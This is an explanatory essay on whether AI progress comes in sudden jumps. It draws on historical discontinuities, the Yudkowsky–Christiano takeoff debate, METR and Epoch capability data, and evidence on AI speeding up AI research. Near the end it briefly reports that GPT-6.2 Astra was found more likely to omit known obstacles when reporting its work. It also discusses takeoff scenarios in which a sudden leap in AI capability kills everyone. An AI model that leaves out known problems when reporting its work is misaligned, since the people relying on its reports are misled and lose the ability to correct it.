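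Other jumps took a very large effort. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives for their weight rose roughly fourfold, to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT's power for its weight, but they relied on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s that lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, apparently because its designer thought such a ship would be a good idea.

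Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took over a week to carry a letter. The telegraph was a large jump in speed for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts found most of its jumps in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. This counts somewhat against a jump in autonomy, because developers are working hard to make agents useful, and usefulness is closer to a product's main job than to a single feature.

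Neither of the two AI trends in the survey contained a discontinuity. Chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years.

Jumps often marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, the faster progress after a jump may matter more than the size of the jump.

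### Yudkowsky's case for a leap

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated in writing whether AI would follow the usual pattern. The debate began with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay that predicted a "slow takeoff".

Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

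Yudkowsky relied most on comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, he argued, but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must have been enough to turn an ape that was good at ape problems into one that could eventually build nuclear reactors. He held that for some possible minds, a small change in design produces a large gain in capability.

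As an illustration, he supposed that chimps already have perception, concepts, memory of events and memory for skills, and that adding "some reflection" produces a human. This closely resembles the argument about text correction, in which models have nearly everything except the ability to examine their own work. But he offered no evidence that reflection was the missing part.

He also argued that a nearly finished technology can be nearly worthless. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was of little use an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. He couldn't think of an earlier company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and reached a tenth of its value.

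The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument about people. Einstein's brain was much like those of other physicists, yet he achieved far more, so a small difference in ability may have a large effect near the top. One commenter replied that being slightly ahead of everyone else is enough to make the discoveries first, just as a runner who wins every race by a second collects all the gold medals. Another commenter pointed out that evolution never selected people for physics, so a lucky variation could still improve that ability a lot, whereas developers already train AI models on abstract reasoning.

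### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the chimp argument in much the same way. Evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to design reactors. An ability that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when it becomes a by-product of something else. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so if a general ability to learn and reason is valuable, they will build a poor version of it as soon as they can. People will then use that version and pay for a better one.

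Yudkowsky replied that this explains why evolution took the path it did but doesn't make the human design any less possible, so engineers could still come across it before a weaker version had spread through the economy. He added that an AI with the first traces of general reasoning could have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code, and that its developers could quickly give it 100 times as much computing power.

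The chimp comparison does seem to show that a small change to a mind *can* have an enormous effect. It is much weaker evidence that AI will improve that way, because it is a single case and evolution selected for something else. Intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, also existed over a very long period. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception to the usual pattern and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

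Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky pointed out that it contained little new technology but broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano thought increased spending explained much of this, because a large team had taken over a problem that had previously received little funding. He expected fewer such surprises once companies were investing heavily in every important part of AI, as they now are.

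Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about feedback. Christiano expected mediocre self-improvement to come before great self-improvement, and Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If each releases 1.001, the reaction can grow without limit. The same threshold applies to error correction, where mistakes multiply if each repair introduces more than one new mistake on average.

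However, at 1.001 the reaction takes nearly 700 rounds to double, so it is sudden only if each round is short. A round takes a tiny fraction of a second in a reactor, but in AI research someone has to run experiments and train a model, which can take months. Christiano accepted that the rounds might get shorter. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether the world would see AI's effects build up before progress became that fast.

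### Time horizons

The record since 2021 provides a partial test of whether AI progress has come in jumps. The 50% time horizons below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and METR's later measurements, and are mostly for software and research tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
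| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected its method, which cut some recent figures by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length, so the result for Mythos Preview could reflect a large jump or none.

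The biggest step between neighbouring models with firm figures is from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which took two and a half months. At the pace since 2019, that gain would have taken about seven and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about five months early. By the faster pace since 2024, it was only about one month early, and the uncertainty in each model's horizon could account for that month.

METR has since published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the leading models in this update, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was reportedly about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about three and a half times in the 13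 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every 3.7 months. The figures are second-hand and the newer tasks differ from the old ones, but the figures give no sign of a sudden leap between the two models.

AI Impacts' definition is very demanding when a trend grows this fast. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. An agent would have to go from doing an hour's work to doing 200 years' work in a single step. A much smaller advance could still transform many jobs, so for AI it makes sense to look for jumps worth a year or two of progress at the earlier rate.

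### Whether reasoning models caused a jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The table below projects that earlier pace forward from GPT-4's score.

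| Model | Date | Actual score | Score at the old pace | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 140 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 145 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 154 | 13 |

Scores have kept moving further above the old trend line, which means progress sped up. A single jump would have left a constant gap. By September 2026, the gap equaled about 20 months of progress at the old pace and had built up over two years or more.

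Reasoning models probably explain much of the change, although OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's turning point. Epoch estimated that point from a limited number of models, so a gap of a few months isn't strong evidence against the explanation. But o1 itself was only about three months ahead of the old trend. Most of the lead came from later models, as developers spent more on reinforcement learning and found better ways to use it.

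A method that takes few resources to introduce can therefore change the rate of progress for years, even if its first effect is small. A text-correction fix of this kind might lead to a long period of faster improvement without immediately producing autonomous workers. Hilton expects the boost from reinforcement learning to be temporary, but growth in Epoch's index has not slowed so far. The index rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

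### ARC-AGI-3

The best candidate for a jump is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI has to learn by playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

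That is a very large rise for six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation's president called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change". But the test had no earlier trend, so nobody can say how many years early the result arrived. The July score also shows at least one large step along the way. A test introduced when every model scores near zero is likely to cover the stretch when scores rise fastest, and Epoch's broader index rose at about its usual rate over the same six months.

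OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same test. The two scores come from different harnesses (scaffolds). The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. For the higher score, the foundation used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Switching harnesses added 37 points without any change to the model.

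This is one of the clearest recent cases of a small step having a large effect, but the addition seems to have helped more with memory than with correction. The games are also closed and predictable, and the foundation doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI.

### Coding agents in late 2025

Several developers, including AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, also reported that coding agents suddenly became usable around December 2025, after a long period in which they mostly weren't.

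METR's measurements show no jump at that time. Between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon rose by about half, slower than the trend. The developers could still be right about their own experience, because a gradual improvement can make people change their habits abruptly.

Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in an hour, or spend 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 15 minutes cleaning up and then an hour doing the job by hand.

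| Agent's success rate | Average time when delegating |
|---|---|
| 35% | 64 minutes |
| 45% | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes |

A sensible programmer would never use the agent for this job at a 35% success rate but would always use it at 45%, even though it then saves only four minutes. Many programmers do similar work with the same few models, so they may well start using agents for it in the same month. A modest improvement in correction could cause such a shift, either by making success more likely or by leaving less to clean up after a failure.

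Reports of a sudden change also recur. In September 2026, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model one of "a new class of models" that are fully capable AI engineers. The publication based this on more than 20 billion tokens of use before the model's release. But if coding agents made a decisive advance in December 2025 and another nine months later, each was probably a noticeable point in steady progress.

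The history of coding tools fits Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, had appeared suddenly at a high level and that its abilities would later jump. Christiano called it almost useless and predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He expected these to greatly speed up programming before AI transformed the world. Developers used weak assistants for years before they had agents that could finish a job.

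### The spread of use

If agents had suddenly become able to do general work, companies would probably have started using them quickly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by a Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased some measures of coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026). Downloads had not risen to match.

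This is some evidence against broad autonomy arriving suddenly, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky predicted that regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late. Christiano's forecast requires a large economic effect before any final leap, and the economy is still far from doubling in four years.

### The speed of AI research

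AI research is where feedback could turn a slope into something more like a jump. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026, did not find that AI had brought about a sustained doubling in the speed of research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

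A later investigation by METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, points to a greater speedup. METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not. They saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, though their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

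At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. This again looks like a steeper slope, and it puts the company only about a year ahead of its old trend. METR's staff also heard that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that little of the work was fully autonomous. Useful but limited systems are therefore speeding up research before any system can do it alone, as Christiano predicted. A feedback loop that keeps getting stronger could still end in the rapid change both men expected.

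A steady trend in the same data can look like a jump to outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. With the unreleased models included, the points suggest a general acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in its safety framework. A model can reach that level after a small improvement, so the label by itself isn't evidence of a jump. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Better detection of mistakes would be less useful to the people relying on an agent if the agent didn't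 tell them what it had found.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI progress is accelerating rapidly. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

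METR's estimate for Anthropic and Naam's account of OpenAI could both be correct, because METR was describing progress on well-specified tasks and Naam was describing messier work. Faisal reports a similar split in METR's November update, in which no model met the required standard on work that depended on judgement. If that is right, progress has been fastest on tasks where an agent can get a clear signal that it has made a mistake.
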